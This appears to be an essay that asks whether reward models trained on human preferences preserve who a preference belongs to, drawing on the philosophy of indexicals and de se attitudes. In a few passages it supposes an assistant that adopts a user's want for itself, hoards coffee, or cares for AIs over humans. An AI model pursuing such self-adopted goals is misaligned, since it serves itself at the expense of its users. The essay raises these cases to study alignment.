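# Do Learned Reward Models Preserve Who a Stated Preference Is About?

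## What can a machine take "I want coffee" to mean?

Companies train AI systems on human preferences. People tell a system what they want, or pick the better of two answers, and developers adjust the system until it gives more of what people picked. Each preference belongs to someone, and most are for someone's benefit. In "I want coffee", "I" refers both to the person who wants the coffee and to the person who is to drink it. Linguists call "I", "you", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. A system that learns from "I want coffee" has to replace "I" with something more lasting, and the replacement can be wrong. This is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

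Suppose Alice says "I want coffee" to an assistant that runs the kitchen of the flat she shares with Bob. The assistant can order beans, brew coffee and pour it. Bob uses it too, and coffee makes him ill. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of assistant as an interactive system built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model interprets what people tell it, produces answers or plans, or operates tools on their behalf. The assistant could learn any of four things from Alice's sentence.

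| Reading | Lesson learned | Alice speaks, alone in the flat | Bob speaks, Alice is in the next room | For the machine itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-bound | "Alice has coffee" | Pours Alice a cup | Takes Alice a cup; has no reason to pour one for Bob | Nothing |
| Role-bound | "Whoever is the user has coffee" | Pours Alice a cup | Pours Bob a cup, which makes him ill; Alice gets none | Nothing |
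| Personless | "Everyone has coffee", or "there is more coffee" | Pours Alice a cup, or just brews more | Pours for both, and Bob falls ill | Nothing for its own sake |
| Self-adopted | "I, the machine, have coffee" | Pours Alice a cup only if that helps it to get or keep coffee | Treats Bob the same way | Orders coffee and keeps it |

A real assistant would also have learned other things, including to avoid making people ill, and that might well stop it from pouring coffee for Bob. But what it learned about coffee would be just as wrong.

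While Alice is alone, most of these differences are invisible. Let c(x) = 1 if x has coffee and c(x) = 0 if not. The person-bound goal is then c(Alice), the role-bound goal is c(user), and the "everyone" version of the personless goal is the sum of c(x) over all the people in the flat. Alice is both the user and the only person there, so the three values are equal whatever the assistant does. Observing it on a thousand such mornings would not show which goal it had learned. If Bob then comes in and takes over as the user, the three goals rank outcomes differently. A cup for Alice alone scores 1 on the person-bound goal, 0 on the role-bound goal and 1 on the personless goal. A cup for Bob alone scores 0, 1 and 1, and a cup for each scores 1, 1 and 2.

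Under the self-adopted reading, the machine wants the coffee for itself. Because the machine is always present as a possible recipient, this reading can lead to different behaviour from the others even when Alice is the only person there, provided only one cup is left. When coffee is plentiful, the difference can go unnoticed. An assistant that orders beans for itself also fills Alice's cupboard, and a log showing only that the beans arrived is consistent with all four readings. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the source of the coffee example, guards against this outcome by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising reward for the human.

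A machine that hoards coffee is a minor worry, but the same ambiguity affects larger concerns. *de dicto and de se reference matters for alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a machine that tries to copy the human concern for human suffering. The machine could care about humans. It could care about whatever meets the standard by which humans think they deserve concern, which might not be humans. Or it could copy the pattern "care about your own kind", and so care about AIs.

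Alice meant something close to the person-bound reading. She also meant this morning, so an assistant that brings her coffee at midnight has lost the "now" in much the same way as it might lose the "I". But developers need not always want person-bound lessons. If Alice asks for an explanation in a language she can read, they will want the assistant to do the same for every user. The lesson that carries over well from that request is "give each user what that user asks for", and it gets Bob tea when he asks for tea. The role-bound reading of the coffee sentence instead gives coffee to whoever speaks next, so Bob gets coffee even when he asks for tea. Philosophers have argued at length over why wants expressed with "I" are hard to restate in other terms, and there is a formal account of which goals remain when the person is removed.

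### From a stated preference to behaviour

*Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of the last third of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, gives the economist's definition of a preference, which Russell adopts: whatever a person would rather choose from a set of options. This definition includes the person who chooses but not who gets the thing chosen. The recipient has to be part of the description of the options, as in "Coffee for Alice or tea for Alice?" rather than "Coffee or tea?"

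Trained systems usually learn preferences from comparisons. For example, developers might show Alice the question "What should I drink this morning?" with two draft replies, one recommending coffee and the other tea, and ask which is better. If she picks coffee, they store the question, the reply she chose and the reply she rejected. The stored question contains the word "I", but the record has no information about who it refers to.

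The developers use many such records to train a reward model, which scores a response or an outcome. They fit it so that chosen replies tend to score higher than rejected ones. They then use the scores to train or select the behaviour of another system. The system they train has a policy, which is the rule it uses to pick its next action given what it has observed so far. In an assistant, the policy is the language model, which takes in the conversation so far and produces the next words. Training shifts the policy towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. When Bob asks the finished assistant what he should drink this morning, it recommends coffee.

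Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, note that this procedure typically reduces preferences to one number. They find the same narrowing in the standard conversation template, which has one slot each for the developer's instructions, the user and the assistant. When several people talk to the same system, the interfaces tested in the paper put them all in the user slot, with their names written as ordinary text. According to Yang and colleagues, this leaves the model without an explicit representation of who the user is. That makes the role-bound reading easy to fall into but not inevitable, because a language model can still read the names.

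Some of the judgements used in training don't come from any individual. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude itself uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses, that can train later versions. The preferences in this data belong to the company, and the individual user appears in them only as a type. The constitution defines users by the part they play in the conversation, which is a sensible rule for deciding whom to serve. It would become the role-bound reading only if the assistant applied Alice's particular wishes to the next person in that role.

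### The person who wants and the person who gets

In "I want coffee," the person who wants the coffee is also the person who is to have it, so it is easy to miss that these are two roles. Different people fill them when Alice, booking flights, says, "I want my mother to have the aisle seat." Alice has this preference, so she is its holder. Her mother is the beneficiary, the person for whom Alice wants the seat.

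An assistant can lose track of the beneficiary or the holder separately. If it loses the beneficiary, it puts Alice on the aisle. If it loses the holder, it may record that Alice's mother likes aisle seats, which could be false. Perhaps her mother loves the window, but has a bad knee that makes Alice want her on the aisle. The mistake does no harm on this trip, since her mother gets the seat Alice asked for, but it does when her mother later books for herself and the assistant puts her on the aisle again. The four readings apply here too. "My" shifts with the speaker just as "I" does, so a role-bound learner would put Bob's mother on the aisle when Bob books. A personless learner would favor an aisle seat for every mother.

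An assistant can also lose track of whose preference it heard when people talk over one another. Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of assistants built for one user and describe, among other effects, assistants mistaking a third party's speech for the main user's input. If Bob calls "no coffee for me" from the hallway and the assistant cancels Alice's order, it has interpreted the words correctly but attributed them to the wrong person.

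Anthropic's constitution draws a related distinction between principals, on whose behalf Claude should act, and people whose interests Claude should weigh without taking instructions from them. If someone asks Claude to translate a conversation, that person is a principal and the other party is not. Similarly, when Alice gives the instructions, Bob is a third party. The assistant does not take instructions from him, but it should still weigh the harm that coffee does him. This distinction does not exactly match the one between holder and beneficiary, because a third party may be the person a request is meant to help, as Alice's mother is, or may only be a bystander. The constitution describes how Anthropic intends its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave.

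Machine learning adds another party, the system that pursues the goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a mathematical paper on when goals can be expressed as a reward to maximise, first assumes that the agent with the preferences is also the agent that maximises. It then considers a case it describes as common in practice, where a designer has the preferences and a separate agent maximises. In the flight booking, Alice wants the flight, her mother gets it and the assistant pursues it. The self-adopted reading results if the pursuer takes the beneficiary's place.

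### Where the person can be lost

The information that the preference is Alice's can be lost when the assistant interprets her sentence, when the reward model learns to assign scores, or when the policy learns to score well. Evidence of a loss at one of these stages doesn't establish a loss at the others, so each has to be tested separately.

Interpretation is the easiest of these to check. We can ask the assistant who wants coffee and whether Bob should have some, and see if the answers are right. LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that linguistic communication is necessary for robust alignment between the values of machines and people. That doesn't make it sufficient, because an assistant could understand very well what people intend and still not be faithful to it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial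 AI*, published in October 2026, asks for both. It wants models to understand human intentions and values, and to remain faithful to what people intend.

The learned score can fail to reflect that a preference is Alice's, even if nobody has misread a word. Suppose ten people compare the two replies to the question about what to drink. Seven choose coffee, three choose tea, and the records leave out their names. A reward model that fits these records well will score the coffee reply above the tea reply for anyone who asks, including the three who chose tea. This holds even if the reward model is a converted language model that handles pronouns very well, because its input never included who made each choice.

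The policy can go wrong even when the reward model is accurate. Suppose the reward model returns 1 whenever Alice has coffee and 0 whenever she does not, and the developers train the assistant only on mornings when Alice is alone. A policy that serves Alice and a policy that serves whoever is speaking would both get the maximum reward. Which one the assistant learns therefore depends on other influences, such as habits that the language model picked up from its earlier training on text. A machine's "goal" in this sense is the outcome that its choices tend to bring about across different situations, and the training covers only one kind of situation.

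The remedies also differ. If the score is right and the policy has learned the wrong goal, the developers can add Bob to the training episodes, and a policy that pours coffee for whoever speaks will start to score lower. If the score itself doesn't track whose preference it is, more training against it won't fix the problem, and may weaken whatever ability the language model had to keep track of who is who.

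Good behaviour can also be misleading. If Bob mentions that coffee makes him ill, the assistant might offer him tea even though its reward model would have scored coffee higher for anyone who hadn't mentioned a problem with it. Most of the available experiments test finished assistants, which measures interpretation fairly directly but reveals goals only in the situations that the testers thought to set up. To find out how much the score depends on who is asking, a tester has to query the reward model itself, giving it the same reply once with Alice as the person asking and once with Bob, and check whether the score changes.

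## Why do philosophers hold that first-person wants are special?

When Alice says "I want coffee", what she says is true exactly when "Alice wants coffee" is true, and anyone can repeat the version with her name. In the 1960s the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that this substitution fails when we report what people think. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, discusses one of his examples, "The editor of *Soul* knows that he is a millionaire", where "he" means "he himself". Suppose the editor reads that the editor of *Soul* is a millionaire, but has forgotten that he took the job. He knows that the editor of *Soul* is a millionaire but does not know that he himself is one. Castañeda claimed that no name or description can replace "he himself" in such a report, because the man might not realise that it fits him.

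The same distinction applies to wants. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, retells Castañeda's story of a soldier who acts heroically in a battle and then loses his memory from an injury. Suppose the soldier later reads about the battle and wants its hero to get a medal. He wants a medal for a man who is in fact himself, but he does not want one for himself. If the army offered it to him, he would tell them they had the wrong man.

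Philosophers call a belief or desire about oneself as oneself *de se*. They contrast it with a *de dicto* attitude, whose content is a proposition, meaning something true or false that a complete sentence can express.

De se beliefs affect what people do. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, and Perry finally realised that he was the shopper. He stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped because he formed a new belief, which he would put as "I am making a mess".

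Perry then tries to state the new belief without "I". Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would make him stop only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and that belief has "I" in it again. A description fails too, because he might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, having forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A & P instead. His belief that the bearded philosopher was making a mess would then be false, although he was right that he himself was making one. Nor is pointing enough, because he could have pointed at his own reflection in a mirror, said truly "He is making a mess", and pushed his cart faster, not realising that he was the man he saw. Perry calls "I" an essential indexical in explanations of this kind, and "now" is another. A professor who knows that the department meeting starts at noon can sit in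 his office at noon until he realises that it starts now.

These cases are meant to refute a traditional view that believing relates a person to a proposition that is either true for everyone or false for everyone. "I am making a mess" was true when Perry said it but would have been false if the next shopper had said it. The sentence alone therefore does not identify such a proposition, and every way of completing it leaves out what made Perry stop.

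### The rule for "I" and the person it refers to

Perry's own solution builds on a distinction David Kaplan drew in *Demonstratives* (1989). Each indexical has a fixed rule of use, which Kaplan calls its character. Millikan, in a revised version of *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), describes this rule as a function from the context in which someone uses the word to what the word refers to. For "I", the function maps each utterance to whoever produced it. The content of a sentence is what a person says with it on a particular occasion. When Alice and Bob both say "I want coffee", they follow the same rule for "I" but express different contents, that Alice wants coffee and that Bob does.

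In Kaplan's view, the rule determines who the sentence is about but isn't part of the proposition it expresses. Suppose Kaplan points at Paul and says, "He now lives in Princeton, New Jersey." If Paul and Charles had disguised themselves as each other and swapped places, the same words and gesture would have expressed a proposition about Charles. But what Kaplan actually said is about Paul, so whether it would have been true in other circumstances depends on where Paul would have lived, regardless of how he looked or whether anyone pointed at him. In the coffee example, the person-bound reading keeps Alice in the content, while the role-bound reading keeps something closer to the rule.

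Perry makes a similar distinction between the state a believer is in and what he or she believes. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same belief state, and we can expect each of them to look in his or her own cart. But they believe different things, because each belief is about a different shopper. A bystander can also believe that Perry is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in the state that goes with "I am making a mess".

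### Wanting to have a property

Perry in the supermarket may have lacked a piece of information about the world, but Lewis describes a case in which nobody lacks any. Two gods inhabit a possible world and know exactly which world it is, so they know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more than before, even though he already knew every true proposition. Lewis concludes that some knowledge is not knowledge of propositions.

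An opponent might answer that there is a second world, just like the first except that the gods have traded places, and that neither god knows which world he lives in. Lewis replies that telling them would not help, because a god who was certain he lived in the first world would still not know which of the two mountains he lived on.

Lewis defines a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. He proposes to replace propositions with properties, and he treats a property as the set of all possible beings that have it. To believe something is then to ascribe a property to oneself. The god who finds out where he is ascribes to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain. Beliefs about the world at large work the same way. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of inhabiting a world where it does. Every proposition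 has a matching property like this one. But no proposition matches a property that some inhabitants of a world have and others lack, and de se attitudes need properties of that kind.

Philosophers often restate the proposal with centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a marked individual and, usually, a marked time. Lewis finds the idea in W. V. Quine, who imagined a cat that wants to get onto a roof because a dog is chasing it. Suppose a world contains two such cats, one safe on a roof and one in a dog's jaws. If we mark the cat on the roof, this world is what the cat wants, and if we mark the other, it is what the cat fears. We can write (w, x) for the world w with individual x marked. A proposition can only sort worlds, so it cannot distinguish (w, x) from (w, y), but a property can.

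Lewis extends this to desire. Suppose the two gods see that their world is very good and want exactly that world. They now have a preference about every proposition, but neither cares much which god he is. If one of them came to want the life on the tallest mountain, he would want more than before, and again the extra want would not be for another proposition. Lewis's other example is wanting to be a poached egg. Whoever wants this is not a poached egg in any world, so the wish would be empty as a proposition, but being a poached egg is a property that poached eggs have.

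Decision theory needs only a small change to represent first-person wants. In the standard theory, an agent chooses by assigning each possibility a probability and a utility, a number for how good it would be. Lewis keeps this method but makes the possibilities centred worlds, each a world paired with an individual in it. He borrows Perry's example of Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library, and supposes that Lingens has worked out that he is one of two such men. One is in the Stanford library and must go down to get out, and the other is in the Widener library and must go up. In the world w where both men go down, u(w, Stanford man) is high for Lingens, because that man gets out, and u(w, Widener man) is low. A utility function of w alone would give only one value, and Lingens needs both to decide.

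The same framework shows how two people can want "the same thing" and still be in conflict. One cup of coffee is left in the flat. Alice and Bob each say "I want it", even though coffee affects Bob badly. Alice's visiting mother wants Alice to have it.

| Who has the want | Property wanted | Outcome that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Having the last cup | Alice gets the cup |
| Bob | Having the last cup | Bob gets the cup |
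| Alice's mother | Living in a world where Alice has the last cup | Alice gets the cup |

Alice and Bob both reach for the cup because they want the same property, getting the cup, but they want opposite outcomes. If w is the world in which Alice gets it, the property is true of (w, Alice) but not of (w, Bob). Alice and her mother want different properties but the same outcome. Moral philosophers call goals like Alice's and Bob's agent-relative, because a full statement of them refers back to whoever has them. A machine that adopted Alice's want exactly as she has it would want the cup for itself, which is the self-adopted reading. To serve her, it would have to want Alice to get the cup, as her mother does.

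### Wants about worlds without oneself

Treating every desire as a desire to have a property creates a problem that seldom arises for beliefs. In *Selfless Desires*, Nolan (2005) points out that many of our desires rank outcomes in which we do not exist, and argues that these desires help explain rational action. It is hard to see how a person could have the property she wanted in an outcome where she does not exist.

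*Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Turner, 2009) sets out the problem with two cases. In the first, a man called Sadsack wants not to exist. On Lewis's account, he wants the property of non-existence, which nothing has in any world, so no world could satisfy him. But there are plainly worlds without Sadsack. In the second, someone wishes for world peace. The wish ought to favour a peaceful world over one full of war, even if that person exists in neither. On Lewis's account it favours neither, because the person isn't in either world to have the property of living at peace.

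The problem arises only for wants about worlds in which the person never lives. Making a will does not raise it, because a woman who wants her children to have the house after her death lives for a while in the world where they get it, so she can have the property of living in such a world.

Turner traces the problem to an assumption about when an attitude fits a world. A desire fits a world when the world satisfies it. The natural rule is that person S's desire for property F fits world w if and only if S has F in w. If S can have properties in w only by existing there, Sadsack's problem follows. Turner's revised rule instead uses p_F(S), the proposition that comes from combining S with F. Combining Sadsack with non-existence, for example, gives the proposition that Sadsack does not exist. Judged from outside a world, this proposition can describe the world correctly even if Sadsack is not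 in it. On the revised rule, the desire fits w if and only if p_F(S) is true of w in this outside sense. Worlds without Sadsack now satisfy Sadsack's desire not to exist. For world peace, p_F(S) is the same proposition whoever S is, so the peaceful world satisfies the desire.

One might object that being non-existent is still a way of being, and that only existing things can be any way at all. Turner lets the objector keep the word "property" and makes the function p_F itself the content of the desire. This small change answers the objection. It also shows that a first-person want has a gap, the "x" in "x has coffee", which the person who has the want fills, so nobody can tell whether an outcome satisfies the want without knowing whose it was.

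### The sceptics' case

Some philosophers think that all these examples are cases of a more familiar problem, in which a person thinks of one thing in two ways without realising that it is one thing. Ninan collects their arguments in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*. One of them, from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's book *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), is a parody of Perry's story. A shopper is looking for Clark Kent, to tell him that he is making a mess, and keeps passing Superman. When the shopper realises that Superman is Clark Kent, he stops looking and tells Superman to clean up. As in Perry's story, a change in belief explains a change in behaviour, and the explanation fails if we swap one name for the other. But the shopper has learned nothing about himself. The standard example of this kind, which goes back to Gottlob Frege, concerns Hesperus and Phosphorus, two names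 for Venus. Ofra Magidor also denies that de se attitudes require any special change to the theory of belief.

The parody succeeds against Perry's supermarket example, since each step of his argument has a counterpart in the Superman case. Lewis's example of the two gods is harder to parody. Even so, a god who knows that the god on the tallest mountain is on the tallest mountain, but not that he himself is, resembles someone who knows that Hesperus is a planet but not that Phosphorus is. Lewis's example is evidence against treating contents as sets of possible worlds, but it does not show that "I" raises a distinct problem for every other theory of content.

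Lewis has another argument, about a madman called Heimson who believes that he is David Hume, as Hume himself did. If what people believe depends only on what is in their heads, and the two heads match in every relevant way, then Heimson and Hume believe the same thing. Since Hume is right and Heimson is wrong, what they believe cannot be true or false absolutely. Ninan answers that many philosophers reject the premise that belief depends only on what is in the head, and that this premise causes similar trouble for beliefs about water, which seem to have nothing to do with "I".

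*Defending Moderate De Se Skepticism* distinguishes radical sceptics, who see no need for a special kind of thought about oneself, from moderate sceptics, who accept this kind of thought but deny that it is indexical. Millikan is a moderate sceptic. She agrees that knowing a bear is approaching Ruth Millikan will not save her if she has forgotten that she is Ruth Millikan. To act, she has to link the danger to a special inner name for herself, which she writes as "@RM" and which connects directly to her ability to move.

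Millikan denies that her inner name for herself, "@RM", works like the word "I". To understand an indexical such as "I", a reader must find out from the context what it refers to. If a postcard arrives with an illegible signature and the words "I am having a good time now", the reader does not know who is having a good time. Millikan needs no such context for "@RM", because it always refers to her, as a proper name would. She also suspects that the self often needs no representation at all. A honeybee's dance shows the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun, though no part of the dance stands for the hive. Similarly, a person's intentions guide only that person's actions, so they need not represent whose actions they are to guide.

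If Millikan is right, philosophers are wrong to call these thoughts indexical, but the thoughts still play a role that no others do. *Defending Moderate De Se Skepticism* responds to Morgan's 2021 argument that they are indexical after all. Morgan reasons that we express such thoughts with "I", and that the best explanation is that the thought and the word share a rule of reference. The paper replies that to use "I" competently, a speaker only has to accept that the word refers to the person she thinks of in this special way, however that thought comes to refer to her.

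### Two hikers and a bear

Ninan concedes the supermarket example to the radical sceptics and looks for a case that cannot be reproduced using names. He starts with two roles that philosophers give the content of an attitude. First, two people who agree about something should believe the same content, and two people who agree on how they would like things to be should desire the same content. Second, contents should explain action, so if someone's beliefs and desires explain what he does, another person with the same beliefs and desires should do the same, other things being equal.

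A bear starts to chase one of two hikers. Both believe that it is chasing him and will maul him unless he curls up and plays dead, and both want it not to maul him. They agree on the facts and on the outcome they want, so their beliefs and desires should have the same contents and lead them to act alike. But he curls up, while his friend shouts for help or tries to distract the bear.

Ninan thinks the hikers have no hidden disagreement, because they share one picture of what is happening and differ only over who in the picture each of them is. Cappelen and Dever resist his argument in another way, by denying that other things are equal. They describe what the hiker does as the action *that he curls up*, which his friend cannot perform. Ninan replies that both hikers can also perform the plain action of curling up, and that this is enough for his argument.

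Nothing similar seems to happen with names. If two people agree that Mark Twain's grave is in Elmira and both want to visit it, both will look for a route to Elmira. Ninan presents this contrast as plausible but does not prove that a bear case with names is impossible. Still, the argument succeeds where the older ones fail, because it needs no premise about what is in people's heads and does not depend on anyone failing to recognise himself, since both hikers know who they are.

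No single content can explain both action and agreement, then, and philosophers respond to this in different ways. Frege held that only the thinker can grasp the content of a first-person thought, which makes agreement hard to explain. Lewis lets one content be true for one person and false for another, which also makes agreement hard to explain. Perry gives each attitude two parts, one for explaining action and one for explaining agreement. The table about the last cup follows Perry, with a column for each part.

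Perry's division also has a flaw. Suppose the hiker in danger is named DN, but neither hiker knows his name. He thinks, "I am in danger and DN is not." She thinks, "You are in no danger, but DN is." They seem to disagree about whether he is in danger. But on Perry's account they agree, because each believes, in one way or another, that this man is in danger.

### Acting without "I" but not without "now"

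The hiker needs a thought about himself to act as he does, but other actions may not require one. *Islands of Perspectival Thought* (Morgan, 2023) discusses Magidor's example, in which she intends that the charity Oxfam receive a donation and reaches into her pocket for a banknote. According to Magidor, she does not also need an intention about herself, just as she does not need one about her shoulder blade, though it has to move too.

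Morgan defends the example by arguing that any explanation of an action has to cover why this person acts when others do not. In the example, it is enough that the intention is Magidor's, because an intention can lead only to actions of the person who has it. Morgan tests this claim on a science-fiction case in which someone remotely controls an unconscious person's body and uses it to shoot the President. Even then, the person who formed the intention acts, and the owner of the body has done nothing.

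An explanation of an action also has to cover why the person acts when they do. Morgan imagines doing a physiotherapy exercise at 12.03. He may have had the intention since breakfast, so having it at 12.03 does not explain why he acts then. An intention to do the exercise "at 12.03" does not explain it either, unless he knows that it is 12.03 now. An intention stays with one person but lasts through many moments. Morgan therefore argues that agency requires thought about "now" but not about "I".

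The argument about "now" is stronger than the argument about "I", which assumes that someone can intend *that Oxfam receive a donation* without intending to bring it about herself. Some philosophers deny this. Even if the assumption holds, Morgan allows that adults will usually also have the thought about themselves. Millikan could accept the need for "now" and still deny that the thought is indexical. On her account, the time at which the professor thinks that the meeting is now represents the time of the meeting, much as the time at which a beaver splashes its tail represents the time of a danger.

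Wants can depend on "now" too. Lewis looks forward to being done with graduate admissions. On the evening he finishes, he will be pleased that the chore is over, not merely that it ends on a certain date, since he already knew the date while he was still doing it.

### Wanting for oneself if the sceptics are right

Even if the radical sceptics are right, Alice having the last cup and Bob having it are different outcomes, and wanting one is not the same as wanting the other. Ninan quotes a slogan from Steven Boër and William Lycan, that attitudes de se are "simply attitudes *de* their owners". On this view, to want coffee for oneself is to want it for a certain person, who happens to be the one who wants it. The holder of a want can still differ from its beneficiary, as when Alice wants an aisle seat for her mother.

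A want is not quite self-interested just because the person who has it is also the person who would benefit. A soldier may want the hero of the battle to get a medal without knowing that he is the hero, and there is nothing selfish about his want. Sceptics can explain this case as they explain the Superman case, by saying that the soldier thinks of one man in two ways. They therefore keep the difference between wanting something for oneself and wanting it for another, and reject only the claim that first-person wants need a special kind of content.

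In the Oxfam case, Magidor's intention need not mention her, because having the intention already settles who will act. A want still has to specify who is to benefit, since having the want does not settle that. If we take Alice out of "I want coffee", what remains is "someone gets coffee", and she could satisfy that want by pouring Bob a cup.

Even when a person says who should receive something, we may not know for whose sake they want it. Barrett's *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* asks which of our satisfied desires make our own lives go better, and suggests that desires differ in their "targets" as well as their objects. For example, a parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own, though the child receives the award in both cases. If winning would make the child miserable, a parent who wants it for the child's sake has a reason to stop wanting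 it, while a parent who wants it for the glory may not.

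## When is it a mistake to drop the person from a preference?

Alice wants coffee, and she also wants the river near her flat to be clean. A system that learned the second preference as "the river is clean" would lose nothing she cares about. But if it learned the first as "someone has coffee", it would lose the fact that the coffee is for Alice.

Her want for coffee is agent-relative, and her want for a clean river is agent-neutral. Thomas Nagel defines both terms for reasons in his Tanner Lecture *The Limits of Objectivity*. A reason is agent-neutral if its general form makes no essential reference to the person it applies to, such as a reason for anyone to want whatever would reduce the wretchedness in the world. It is agent-relative if its general form does refer to that person, such as a reason for anyone to want whatever would be in his own interest.

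Nagel took the terms from Derek Parfit, but he had already drawn the distinction in symbols, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains. He puts every reason in the form "for every person p and every event A, if R is true of A, then p has a reason to promote A". The reason is agent-relative if p appears again inside R. Suppose Alice has a reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. If R is "A will make someone happy", she has just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call as much. If R is "A will make p's friend happy", her reason depends on the friendship and is agent-relative.

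Parfit's own test is whether a rule gives everyone the same aim. Hammerton (2020), in *Relativized Rankings*, applies it to rules about lying. The rule "Each agent must not tell lies" gives Akira the aim that Akira does not lie and Mia the aim that Mia does not lie, so it is agent-relative. A rule that each agent must do her best to ensure that everyone is honest gives them both the same aim, so it is agent-neutral. But this second rule could also be read as giving Akira the aim that Akira ensures honesty and Mia the aim that Mia ensures it. Hammerton therefore counts a rule as agent-relative only if no reading of it gives everyone the same aim.

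A want depends on who has it if two agents given the same goal would aim at different outcomes. Alice and Bob aim at different outcomes if each wants "I have coffee", but at the same outcome if each wants "the river is clean". For wants, this test is safer than searching for pronouns. Philip Pettit proposed that a reason is agent-relative if nobody can state it fully without a pronoun that refers back to the person whose reason it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that some philosophers take reasons to be facts and recognise no special first-person facts. For them, "coffee now would please me", said by Alice at eight, states the same fact as "coffee at eight would please Alice", so the pronoun doesn't show whether the reason is agent-relative.

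### Two egoists with the same want

Lewis's utilities for centred worlds can represent both of Alice's wants. The utility u(w, i) measures how well world w satisfies a want when individual i has that want. For coffee, u(w, i) = 1 if i has coffee in w, and 0 if not. For the river, u(w, i) = 1 if the river is clean in w, and 0 if not, whoever i is. A want is agent-neutral if u ranks worlds in the same order for every i, and agent-relative if the order can change with i.

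In Nagel's example of an agent-relative reason, something is in Jones's interest and against Smith's, so Jones has a reason to want it to happen and Smith has the same reason to want it not to happen. Suppose both men are egoists, who care only about their own welfare, and have applied for the same job. Let u(w, i) be the welfare of person i in world w. If Jones gets the job, u is 9 for Jones and 4 for Smith. If Smith gets it, u is 4 for Jones and 9 for Smith. The two men have the same function u but rank the two worlds in opposite ways.

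No single ranking of worlds V(w) can represent both Smith's and Jones's preferences, because it has no place for an individual. It would have to put the world where Jones gets the job above the other world to match Jones's preference, and below it to match Smith's. Adding up their welfare doesn't help, because the total is 13 in both worlds and neither man is indifferent about who gets the job.

One might instead write one person's name into a ranking that everyone shares. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, shows why this fails in moral theory. Most people think that Franz ought not to commit a murder even to stop Hans and Jens from committing one each. A theory could deliver this verdict by ranking a murder by Franz as worse than the other two together. But if everyone shares that ranking, Hans ought to commit a murder whenever that is the only way to stop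 Franz from committing one. This cannot be right, because there is nothing special about Franz. A shared ranking that names one person is absurd as a moral theory because it requires everyone to serve that person, but it may be just what designers need for a machine whose job is to serve one person.

### A separate ranking for each person

The alternative is to give each person their own ranking of outcomes. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether consequentialism can do this and what it would lose. Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome, and traditional versions use one ranking for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates the difficulty using the example of Abe, who could break a promise to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Most people think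 he should keep his promise. But two broken promises are worse than one, other things being equal, so consequentialism with a shared ranking implies that he should break his.

In 1982 the economist Amartya Sen suggested that the ranking of outcomes could depend on who is evaluating them. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he can rank the world where he keeps his word above the world where Bert and Carl keep theirs, while a bystander ranks them the other way. Douglas Portmore turned this into a general method in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007). If a rival theory treats something as relevant to whether an act is right, the method treats it as relevant to how outcomes rank. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* quotes James Dreier's claim that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act. Campbell Brown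 disagrees, arguing that some theories can't be recast this way. Dreier (1993) had already argued in *Structures of normative theories* that the contrast between agent-neutral and agent-centred theories is more important than the one between consequentialists and their opponents.

Schroeder accepts the formal move but asks what "better relative to Abe" means. It cannot mean "better for Abe", because keeping a promise may leave him much worse off. If the phrase is only a technical label, "more orange relative to Abe" would do just as well. But a theory that told people to bring about whatever is most orange relative to them would have none of the appeal of one that tells them to do what is best.

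In an earlier paper, *Not So Promising After All*, Schroeder (2006) argues that the relative version even contradicts the idea that made consequentialism attractive, that anyone may always bring about the most good. Portmore treats "good" as an indexical, like "I", so what it refers to depends on the speaker. Suppose that only a murder by Hans would prevent murders by Franz and Jens. Franz agrees that Hans ought to refrain. But Franz ranks a murder he commits as worse than one by Hans or Jens, so when he says "the most good", he means the outcome in which Hans commits murder. Franz therefore has to deny that Hans may bring about the most good.

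Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, asks why Jones should act on his own point of view and not on Smith's if many points of view are equally correct. Regan argues that "Because it is mine" does not answer the question, since Jones can state truly how things rank from either position. He admits that this argument is weaker than his others, but he also raises a practical problem. Suppose a theory requires each parent to favour his own child, and Jones asks Smith whether to help his own child or Smith's. Under that theory, Jones should help his own child, but Smith should advise him to help Smith's.

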